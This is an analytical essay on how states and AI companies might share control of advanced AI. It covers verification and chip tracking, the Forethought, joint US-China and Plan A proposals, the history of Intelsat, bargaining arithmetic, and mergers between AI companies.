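Better inspection methods can also help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

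The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an arms control deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The other side would see the violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. But a joint owner that has closed its laboratories and shared its methods can end up much worse off, as Britain did, than if it had stayed out.

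### Watching for a secret AI project

Engineers and diplomats have proposed several safeguards for AI, which work against different breaches.

| Safeguard | Secret project | Seizure by the host | Leaving with what was learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Can find it | Can give some warning | Little help |
| Chip tracking | Can find the computers it needs | Little help | Limits what the leaver can build |
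| Computers spread across members | Little help | Limits what one host can take | Leaves the others with computers |
| Shutdown switches | No help | Can make seized computers useless | No help |
| Weights that need a quorum | No help | Can keep the model locked | Keeps the leaver from taking the model |
| Equal computing power | Little help | Limits the host's advantage | Keeps the odds closer to even |

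In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate how easily states could verify different kinds of agreement. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, because members of a joint institution learn much about its work. Partners that already share their methods also risk exposing fewer secrets when they inspect the shared laboratory.

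Showing that no partner has another project elsewhere is harder. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Counting from 2025, that would be 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to have automated AI research more than a year before then.

The proposed method is a more elaborate version of the missile sensor. While a data centre runs, it produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that tie it to the data and code it used without revealing them. Later, the country being checked puts the real data into a neutral data centre that the parties built and secured together. The commitments show that this is the same data the original data centre used. The other country's secret tests then run on it, and only the results come out, so inspectors can learn whether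 a training run broke the rules without seeing how it worked.

Some leading AI chips can already produce such commitments through "confidential computing", which hides data even from whoever operates the machine. Separate devices attached to the network could also produce them. These might take only several months to design, build and install, though nobody knows how hard or costly it would be to use them everywhere. Putting new monitoring features into the chips themselves would take years. It would also be hard to prove that a new chip had no hidden functions, because taking a finished one apart to check would destroy it.

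None of this works at a data centre that inspectors don't know about, so they also need to find the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to do this. The agreement is meant to halt the development of superintelligence, but a joint project would need similar rules to stop its members from building rivals. Governments would track new chips from the few companies able to make them, and would look for existing ones through company records, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

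Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, with inspectors working beside the chips until automatic monitoring was ready. They also say it could expose sensitive information and that better AI methods could weaken it. Harack and colleagues say the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones, so a tracking system that ignored them would miss hardware that could be used for advanced AI.

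The permitted size of a training run also matters. Scher and colleagues would ban new runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval only above $10^{27}$, a limit a thousand times higher. Companies would accept the higher limit more easily, but it would also let a secret project do much larger runs without exceeding it.

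Chip tracking is also one of the few defences against an owner that leaves with what it has learned. Its engineers will still know the training methods, but the other owners may be able to keep it from getting enough chips to use them. That would require the cooperation of the chipmakers' governments, and it would do little against a country that makes its own chips.

### Keeping the host from taking over

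Forethought's plan has three protections against a takeover by the United States, which would host half the project's computers. First, the other half would be spread among the other founding members. Second, all founders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Third, the project would encrypt the model's trained parameters, or weights, and give each founder a part. The plan is a sketch, and its author, William MacAskill, expects many of the details to be wrong.

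Spreading the computers applies the old idea of a "strategic balance" and needs little new technology. It mainly requires training one model across distant sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become possible with little loss of efficiency. They call this assumption pessimistic because it would also let a cheat spread a secret project across many small data centres. The balance in Forethought's plan is rather uneven. If the United States seized its half of the computers, the other eight founders would have about 6 percent each on average and could match it only by acting together.

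A shutdown switch makes the computers less attractive to seize, because they can be disabled. A switch that cuts off the power or the network would be fairly easy to build, but a host with its own engineers in the building could bypass it. It would be safer to use chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a digital licence from the other members. If that required new chips, it would face the delays that Harack and colleagues describe. Even if the switch worked perfectly, any founder could threaten to use it to get better terms, and once hospitals and armies depended on the system, the members might not dare to shut it down.

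Encrypting the weights would protect the model itself, because two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to unlock them. The United States and its four intelligence partners would have only five votes, so they could not unlock the weights by themselves, even though the United States alone would have a majority in ordinary votes. In a project with only two owners, both would have to agree, so either could block any use of the model.

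Cryptographers have known for decades how to split a key in this way. But the computer running the model has to unlock the weights to use them, and that computer is in some country's territory. Confidential computing might keep the weights hidden from the host. But Harack and colleagues still list its resistance to extremely sophisticated attacks as a research priority, and a government trying to seize a superintelligence would mount that kind of attack. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

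### Keeping the owners evenly matched

The owners could also try to stay equally strong outside the project. If both have the same computing power and know the project's methods, an owner that leaves will have about an even chance in any later race. In the example, each owner's fallback would remain near 35, well below the 45 it gets by staying.

Harack and colleagues think states could probably verify a transfer of chips today, though the sender would have to accept the risk that the receiver misuses them. Keeping each side's total equal would also require tracking chips. But equal computing power doesn't guarantee equal chances, because one side may have better engineers or a secret method that gets more out of each chip. Harack and colleagues assume that such methods may improve quickly.

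A leader may refuse to give up its advantage. Suppose A starts with a 0.8 chance of winning, so its fallback is 56. Equal computing power would raise B's fallback to 35, leaving A at most 55 of the joint project's 90. A would therefore refuse unless B paid it something in advance. If A started with a 0.7 chance, its fallback would be 49, and a deal would be possible without that payment.

Staying ready to race also costs money. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war". Coe and Vaynman consider the cost of inspections trivial compared with the cost of arming. Two AI owners that trusted their inspections could save most of what they would otherwise spend on reserve laboratories and idle chips. If each had to spend 10 on these reserves, the joint project would be worth only 70 to them, the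 same as a race.

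## On what terms might states join one project?

Inspections and spare computers protect the terms the owners agree on, and proposals for those terms differ widely. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two rivals own one laboratory as equals. Forethought's plan, written by William MacAskill in January 2026, starts with the United States and its allies. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which separate systems are slowed down and none are shared.

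| | Who joins | Who decides | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China laboratory | Both governments, through a merger of one leading company from each country | Not specified | A national version of the model and about half the computing power each |
| American-led coalition | Nine democracies at first, then other countries and large companies | The United States on ordinary matters, a wider majority on major ones | Profits in proportion to shares, with a tenth of the shares reserved for countries that keep the rules |
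| Plan A | The United States and China, then other countries | Each government over its own companies, under limits both accept | Separate models, which people everywhere can use |

### Equal shares for the United States and China

Goldstein and Salib want both countries to reach transformative AI at the same time, so that neither can dominate the other. They reject disarmament because it would sacrifice too much of the medicine, science and wealth that advanced AI could produce. Building fewer missiles, by contrast, frees money for other uses such as schools.

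The proposal relies on the fact that copying a model costs almost nothing and one country's use of it doesn't interfere with another's. If the leader always handed over its best model, the follower would catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive military advantage. But the leader could secretly build a better model and hand over the second best. A joint laboratory removes that worry as long as it is the best in the world, because both countries then know that they have the most advanced models.

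Two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge to form the laboratory, which Goldstein and Salib call "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it. It would train one base model and adapt a version to each country's politics and values. The countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, about equally, because owning the best model is little use to a country if its rival can run 10,000 copies for every one it runs.

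With two versions, the owners wouldn't have to agree on a single policy and could skip much of the bargaining over priority weights. They would still have to decide together what the base model may learn to do and when to stop training it. Goldstein and Salib give no voting rule for these decisions, so two equal owners who disagreed would be deadlocked. Separate versions also make it easy to leave, because once each government has its own copy, either could take it and continue training alone.

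Equal shares suit the follower better than the leader. In the worked example, half the joint project is worth 45, so a leader that put its chance of winning a race above 64 percent would refuse an equal split.

Free copying could change that. Suppose 40 of the prize of 100 comes from uses such as medicine, which both countries can enjoy in full, and 60 comes from power over rivals, which they must divide. Equal partners would then get 70 each (40 + 30), or 63 after allowing for the 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning also expects 63 from racing, so a leader with lower odds would do better with equal shares. The calculation assumes that the winner of a race would give the loser nothing and that neither country resents the other's gains. It also slightly overstates the value of sharing, since even medical research needs chips that the other country could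 have used.

OpenSeek would struggle to stay in first place while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are so close together. If Anthropic or Google overtook it, China would have to wonder whether Washington had access to a better system. The governments would therefore have to absorb or hold back every other leading developer, a much bigger task than merging two companies.

### A coalition with an American majority

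Forethought's plan offers the leader far more. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and each would invest in proportion to its share. All countries in good standing would receive 10 percent, half split equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have none, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone.

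Major decisions, such as which values the AI should follow and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second requirement is more important. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 67 percent, just enough to pass a decision. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 remaining votes, slightly more than two-thirds. It would then need the consent of five of the other eight founders only because of the second requirement.

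MacAskill's draft treaty omits the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that wording, an American government could choose the system's values by itself, even though another provision is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. This is presumably an oversight in a rough draft, but a government about to sign would want it fixed.

The American majority is meant to make the plan acceptable to Washington, which could otherwise go ahead alone. MacAskill lists other inducements. The partners would share the cost. Foreign researchers might be reluctant to help build AGI if the United States alone would control it, and some of the best American researchers might accept tight security more willingly in an international project than in a national one. Allies could also give the project priority for advanced chips and stop supplying them to countries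 not in good standing.

The allies could make threats too. They could withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, or sell them to China. They could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Some might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. MacAskill admits that much of this seems unlikely today but expects countries to become bolder as AGI gets closer. He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, since the plan would require little of the United States.

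In terms of the deal condition, the inducements make the joint project worth more and the threats make America's fallback worse. The threats are weaker, because most of the eight rely on the United States for their defence and would hesitate to cut off its chips. Under a plan that requires little of Washington, the other founders also get little in return for taking that risk.

Countries outside the project get a smaller offer. To be in good standing, a country must stop training frontier models. It then gets cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some of the reserved shares. Members would cut off AI-related trade with any country that refused.

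China has about 17 percent of the world's population, so if every country qualified, it would receive around 0.9 percent of the shares. In the worked example, a follower would settle for that only if it put its chance of winning a race at about 1 percent. China could become a member and get more shares, but it would have to pay for them. The trade ban makes refusing worse, though probably by less for a country that already can't buy the best American chips.

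### Why the United States shared its satellites

MacAskill modelled the plan on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites, a technology in which the United States was already ahead. In August 1962, before the United States had consulted any other country, Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with some directors chosen by the president, to build the system with foreign partners.

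The United States didn't need their money or technology. Comsat raised \$200 million from investors, who wanted more shares than it had to sell, and it ordered the first satellite before any international agreement existed. But the main purpose of the system was to win friends, especially in developing countries, and imposing it on them would have won fewer. The satellites also needed ground stations on foreign soil, and the government wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, which planned its own network that would have served mainly rich countries.

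The leader accepted partners because a shared system was worth more to it than one it owned alone. The United States has a weaker version of this motive for sharing advanced AI. It needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, which allies can supply. But only China can offer to stop racing, and the plan does not assume that China will join at the start.

Members signed interim terms in August 1964 and owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. These shares also determined members' votes. Negotiators had based them on expected telephone traffic and counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. Newcomers could hold at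 most 17 percent between them, so the United States would always keep just over half.

A simple majority was enough for most decisions. For important ones, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the United States needed 12.5 votes besides its own. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If members still disagreed on certain urgent matters after 60 days, 8.5 extra votes became enough, and the Europeans could no longer block a decision. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

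Members also had free use of the inventions that came out of Intelsat's contracts. Comsat, an American company, managed the system from day to day.

The Europeans had thought about threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Instead, they got a promise of better terms later. The agreement called for a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and aimed to have these in force a year later. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could expect to be in a stronger position by then. The United States cared most about the early decisions, particularly the choice of satellites in high, fixed positions, which poor countries could use with simpler and cheaper ground stations.

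The United States kept the promise, but slowly. Negotiators met in February 1969 and agreed on a text in May 1971. The permanent agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). It limited the American vote to 40 percent, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. It also allowed regional systems, which the interim terms had not.

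By the time of the renegotiation, the arrangement had done most of what Washington wanted. Intelsat covered the whole world in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A Soviet competitor, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and remained small.

Britain fared much worse under its agreement on the atomic bomb than Intelsat's members did under theirs. One likely reason is that Intelsat's members could still withhold ground stations, which a global network needs around the world. Another is that nobody could use a communications satellite to overpower its co-owners.

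Forethought lists several differences between AI and satellites. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so Intelsat never had to share the most sensitive equipment. AGI would have far more important military uses, and the United States might be less willing to share it. The allies also have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, which should get them better terms but could slow the talks. The Intelsat talks went quickly partly because Europe was so weak, and even then two years passed between the law and the signing.

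The biggest difference between Intelsat and an AI project is whether the leading state expects its power to grow or shrink. In 1964 the United States expected to get weaker, so it gave up little by agreeing to renegotiate later. Forethought accepts that the United States might not make the same trade over AI if its dominance were growing, which is the commitment problem again. Shutdown switches and a divided key to the model are meant to do for the AI project what foreign ground stations did for Intelsat.

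### A bloc without China

Intelsat also left out the leader's main rival. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use negotiations at the United Nations to stall. They lost little by going ahead without the Soviets, because most Soviet long-distance communications were domestic and Moscow had no strong reason to build an international system. China has much stronger reasons to build advanced AI than the Soviet Union had to build such a system.

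Under Forethought's plan, members would stop training frontier models outside the project. This would end the race among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Adding the other eight countries would remove few other competitors, and the biggest foreign competitor would remain.

The plan deals with China by getting well ahead of it. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, then use its lead to go slowly at the most dangerous moments. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable, and he accepts that the plan would bring AGI sooner. His argument is close to Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead and has the same weaknesses.

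A coalition wouldn't rule out a later deal with China, but it would change the terms. Suppose the allies' help raises A's chance of winning from 60 to 80 percent, and B accepts the new estimate. The fallbacks still total 70 and the surplus is still 20, but A now needs at least 62 percent of a joint project, up from 47, and B would accept as little as 16 percent, down from 31. China may not wait for such an offer. A bloc that was speeding up and trying to cut off China's chip supply could provoke the kind of preventive attack that Goldstein and Salib warn about.

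MacAskill lists racing or conflict with China as a disadvantage of his plan when he compares it with a project led by the United Nations. He still prefers the coalition because he thinks it is more feasible and would involve fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and less risk of deadlock in the Security Council.

A single project also concentrates a great deal of power. MacAskill wants a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time, because it would reduce racing, make the model easier to protect from theft and leave more time for safety work. But his main hesitations include concentration of power, bureaucracy and bad decisions. Well-regulated private companies would spread power more widely and might innovate more. A US-only project would concentrate power more than a joint one.

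He argues for a coalition of democracies partly because each member, fearing domination by the others, should insist on checks. He also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is safer than one picked at random. This is a reasonable argument for a council of equals, but it is much weaker when one country has 52 percent of the votes, because the median leader then has no power over ordinary matters.

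Equal ownership by the United States and China would avoid this problem, since neither could outvote the other. But together they could dominate all other countries, and Goldstein and Salib's proposal offers those countries little.

### Slowing down without sharing

Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries move slowly and safely towards superintelligence, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

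Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones, much as Scher and colleagues propose. The scenario estimates that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Every chip would go to a data centre where the other country's auditors could check what it was doing.

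Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling their own models in these centres, below a ceiling on capabilities that both governments would raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s the governments would stop raising it, at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and put those AIs to work on making more powerful ones safe. By the paper's calculations, a country cheating with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose before then.

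China has reason to accept because it shares many of America's fears and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The United States accepts because, in the scenario, a wise president concludes that the situation is out of control and that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down on its own.

Separate ownership doesn't remove the need to divide power. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. It also puts off the question of whose values the most powerful systems should serve. Countries, companies or individuals would give their own AIs whatever values they chose, and the AIs would bargain over any conflicts.

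Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the AI 2040 plan assumes away the hardest part, which is finding terms both countries would accept. To attract China, the plan offers access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Verification can show whether the parties are keeping a bargain, but Friedman argues that it can't make either side agree to an unacceptable division of the gains.

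Some arithmetic shows how far this objection goes. Suppose A and B care only about which of them is ahead. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth −100 and a tie is worth zero, and both rate a catastrophe as badly as losing. With the usual risks and a 60 percent chance of winning, A expects −16 from a race:

$$0.7 \times (60 - 40) - 0.3 \times 100 = -16$$

B's expected payoff is −44. An enforced tie with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is worth −10 to each, so both would accept it. Shared danger can therefore lead to a deal even between governments that care only about their relative position.

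But A would rather race than accept a tie once it puts its chance of winning above 64 percent, the same limit as for an equal share of the laboratory. At 80 percent, it would insist on at least a 62–38 division of power. On these numbers B should accept that division, but the weaker players in the Munich experiment often turned down terms that would have left them better off. So Friedman is right that Plan A's terms suit the follower, and a confident American government would probably want terms more favorable to itself. Verification can still widen the range of terms both sides would accept, because a tie is worth much less if the other side may be secretly breaking it than if both can check.

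Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out the plan. American companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and the Senate has to consent to formal treaties. China can build quickly and direct its companies, but it is badly suited to letting foreigners audit work with military links. Even if its leaders understand the risks, they might prefer a weaker AI they control to a stronger one that exposes their research. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also want concessions. The plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each rival could destroy the other's. Friedman thinks this could tempt one to strike first in a crisis.

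Most of these difficulties would be worse for a jointly owned laboratory. Plan A asks private companies to accept inspectors, whereas OpenSeek would require at least two of them to merge and hand over their methods. Yet Friedman reports that even Plan A gives its own agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

Friedman would start with hotlines, advance notice of certain activities, human control over the use of nuclear weapons and supervised visits to civilian data centres. The United States could relax some export controls in return. Governments could withdraw from any step that went badly, and each step would give the two sides some practice at dealing with each other.

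### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the first two meetings, they agreed to improve communication about AI risks and to extend a trade truce until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

In September the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, says "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes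 that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi added the guardrails and the principle of human involvement in military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the principle covered major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that competition between the two countries would not affect it, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

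These steps are close to the modest start Friedman recommends, except on export controls, where American policy has moved the other way. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, and that China had ordered few while it tried to develop its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

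The announced agreements fall far short of shared ownership, since they give neither country a share in the other's systems, a vote on what the other trains or a right to inspect its data centres. Goldstein and Salib's equal division of computing power would require reversing the chip controls, and a leader that expects its rival's chips to stay years behind has little reason to do that.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen and spoke to Ng's newspaper, thinks the two sides may prefer to make progress on farm trade first, because it is much easier to settle than AI or chips and could help build trust.

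## Would AI companies merge or pool their work?

Unlike the United States and China, American AI companies can sign contracts with each other that a court will enforce, and one company can buy another outright. But competition law may forbid such deals.

A merger removes much of the commitment problem, because no separate partner remains who could cheat. The buyer can also pay cash, so the seller's shareholders don't need a say over the system. That would avoid most of the bargaining over priority weights, though founders who care how their AI behaves may not accept money in place of that say.

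Cash payments don't solve the problem of over-optimism. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, B's owners want at least 42 for their company. Paying them that would leave A with 48 of a joint project worth 90, which is less than the 56 A expects from racing.

AI companies also cannot easily keep employees by contract. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and engineers who disliked a merger could start another rival if they could raise the money for chips.

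Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, so there may be no single prize to win. A follower can sometimes do better than the leader by using the leader's research and waiting until the market is clearer. That makes second place worth more, which can shrink the surplus from merging.

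### When pooling leads to more research

The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published the standard model of research agreements between rivals in 1988. Two firms choose how much research to do, then compete for customers. Each firm's research lowers its own costs, and a fraction $\beta$ of the benefit leaks to its rival. If $c$ is the starting cost of making one unit and $x_i$ is firm $i$'s research, its new cost is

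$$c_i = c - x_i - \beta x_j$$

Firm $i$'s research lowers its rival's costs through the leak, but it also makes firm $i$ a stronger competitor. In the model, the net effect on the rival's sales is proportional to $2\beta - 1$, so research helps the rival if more than half of it leaks. Firms ignore this effect when they set their research budgets separately. If they set them together, they take it into account, and so do more research than they would separately if $\beta$ is above one half and less if it is below.

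The table uses invented numbers. The highest price any customer would pay is 100 above the starting cost, the price falls by 1 for each unit sold, and the cost of research is the square of the amount done.

| Leakage and arrangement | Research per firm | Total sales | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, separate firms | 26.3 | 87.7 | 1,231 |
| 20%, joint research budget | 15.9 | 79.4 | 1,323 |
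| 20%, full merger | 18.3 | 61.0 | 1,524 |
| 80%, separate firms | 17.5 | 87.7 | 1,616 |
| 80%, joint research budget | 31.3 | 104.2 | 1,736 |
| 80%, full merger | 37.8 | 84.0 | 2,101 |

A joint research budget raises profit whether leakage is high or low, but it raises research only when leakage is high. A full merger earns the firms the most profit but is worst for customers, who pay higher prices and buy less. Competition authorities are therefore usually more lenient toward joint research than toward mergers.

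AI companies guard their training methods more closely than their safety research. OpenAI predicted this in its charter, saying it expected to publish less overall but that sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important. If rivals learn a lot from each other's safety research but little from each other's capabilities research, companies that set budgets together would spend more on safety and less on making models stronger than if they set them separately.

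A joint laboratory would probably have the opposite effect on capabilities, because the partners would also share their methods. If leakage rose from 20 percent to 100 percent and the firms set their research budgets together, each firm's costs would fall by 80 instead of 32. Sharing methods could therefore speed up the development of dangerous systems, even though pooling budgets alone could slow a race. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model doesn't include this danger, so all research looks beneficial.

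### How vetoes affect investment

Mutual vetoes protect owners from each other but can make them less willing to contribute. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained why in papers published in 1986 and 1990. No contract can cover every future decision about an asset, and ownership is the right to make the decisions the contract leaves open. An owner's bargaining position therefore depends on what it could do with the asset if the partnership broke down.

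Suppose either A or B can spend 10 on training its engineers to get more out of the joint system, which would then produce 16 more in value. They can't specify the improvement in a contract, so they bargain over the extra 16 afterwards. If each can veto any use of the system, a partner that invests still needs the other's consent to use it, and gets only half the extra value. That half is 8, which is less than the 10 it spent, so neither partner invests.

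If A owned the system outright, it might be able to get 12 of the extra 16 without B. It would then receive that 12 plus half of the remaining 4, or 14 in total, so it would invest. B still wouldn't invest, but this is better than neither company investing.

The conclusion changes if the investment improves the system itself. Suppose B works out a better way to train the model, and A would keep most of the benefit if B left. If A were the sole owner, B could bargain only over the remaining 4 and would get 2, compared with 8 under mutual vetoes. If the work cost 7 instead of 10, both partners would invest under joint ownership, but only A would invest under A's sole ownership. Much of the work on an AI model is of this kind, so vetoes may do less harm than the original theory suggests.

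Computing power and money are less of a problem, since a contract can state how much each partner must provide. A court would find it much harder to tell whether a company had sent its best researchers.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter dates from April 2018, according to Willison (2026).

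The clause gives OpenAI no share of the other project. A purely selfish company would therefore never honor it, but one that cared about the outcome might. With the risks in the worked example, a company with a 30 percent chance of winning should assist its rival if it thinks the rival's success would be at least 51 percent as good as its own. If its chance of winning is 50 percent, the threshold rises to 64 percent. OpenAI's investors might object, since they would get nothing from a rival's success.

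The suggested trigger also works badly in a close race. If AGI had an even chance of arriving within two years, three evenly matched companies would each have only about a one-in-six chance of building it first in that time. OpenAI would be obliged to help only after one rival had pulled well ahead, yet a race is likely to be most dangerous while the companies are close. OpenAI would also decide whether that rival was safety-conscious enough.

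OpenAI has not withdrawn the clause, and the charter was still on its website in August 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires its for-profit company to publish the charter. The memorandum describes the charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission but doesn't mention the promise to assist a rival.

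OpenAI's more recent statements put less weight on the promise to stop competing. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for the company and leaves the promise out. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this is much vaguer than the promise. OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 says that the company follows these five principles.

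OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a different AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison reports that this clause appeared to end in April 2026. The companies had agreed years earlier what would happen when AGI arrived, then changed the terms before it did. Owners who settle their shares early are likely to face pressure to renegotiate them.

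### The merger that OpenAI's board considered

OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then on the board, later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The deal would probably have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The institute says the talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles", which it thinks probably involved the companies' agreements with investors. Sutskever also said that another board member, Helen Toner, had suggested the merger. Toner publicly disputed this.

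The episode is a poor guide to how an ordinary merger would go. OpenAI had lost its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of its employees were threatening to leave, so it suddenly had very weak alternatives to merging. Its directors ran a nonprofit and were freer than most boards to put safety before profit. Altman was back within a week, which left little time to settle anything.

A merger would be slower now because the memorandum requires OpenAI's nonprofit to approve any sale of the company and to give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They might be able to defend a merger with a safer rival on those grounds, though investors would surely argue that it is a financial matter.

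Other combinations have joined laboratories that already had the same owner, or a strong company and a weaker one. Google merged its Brain and DeepMind laboratories in 2023. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, and paid to license its models.

Rivals have also shared some safety work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that funds safety research and runs an information-sharing arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In July 2026 The Information reported that the two were quietly working together in Washington, although it called them "arch enemies". In each case, the companies kept full ownership of their models.

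### Paying someone to arrange the deal

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* offers one explanation for why rivals pool so little. Besides settling who owns the intellectual property and how to check on each other, they have to find out which of their data, chips and methods would be useful together, and draft a contract without revealing secrets before they sign. If all this costs $s$, and pooling multiplies the combined value of the two companies' systems by $k$, each gains

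$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(k-1)(V_i+V_j)-s\big]$$

Suppose two companies each have a system worth 100, and pooling raises the value of each by 10 percent. The total gain is 20, so if a direct deal costs 25 to arrange, each company loses 2.5. But the model assumes only that the cost exceeds some fraction of the gain, so a deal could be profitable. At a cost of 15, each company would gain 2.5.

A matchmaker that specialised in such deals could arrange them much more cheaply and charge a fee. With a fee of 8, each company would gain 6.

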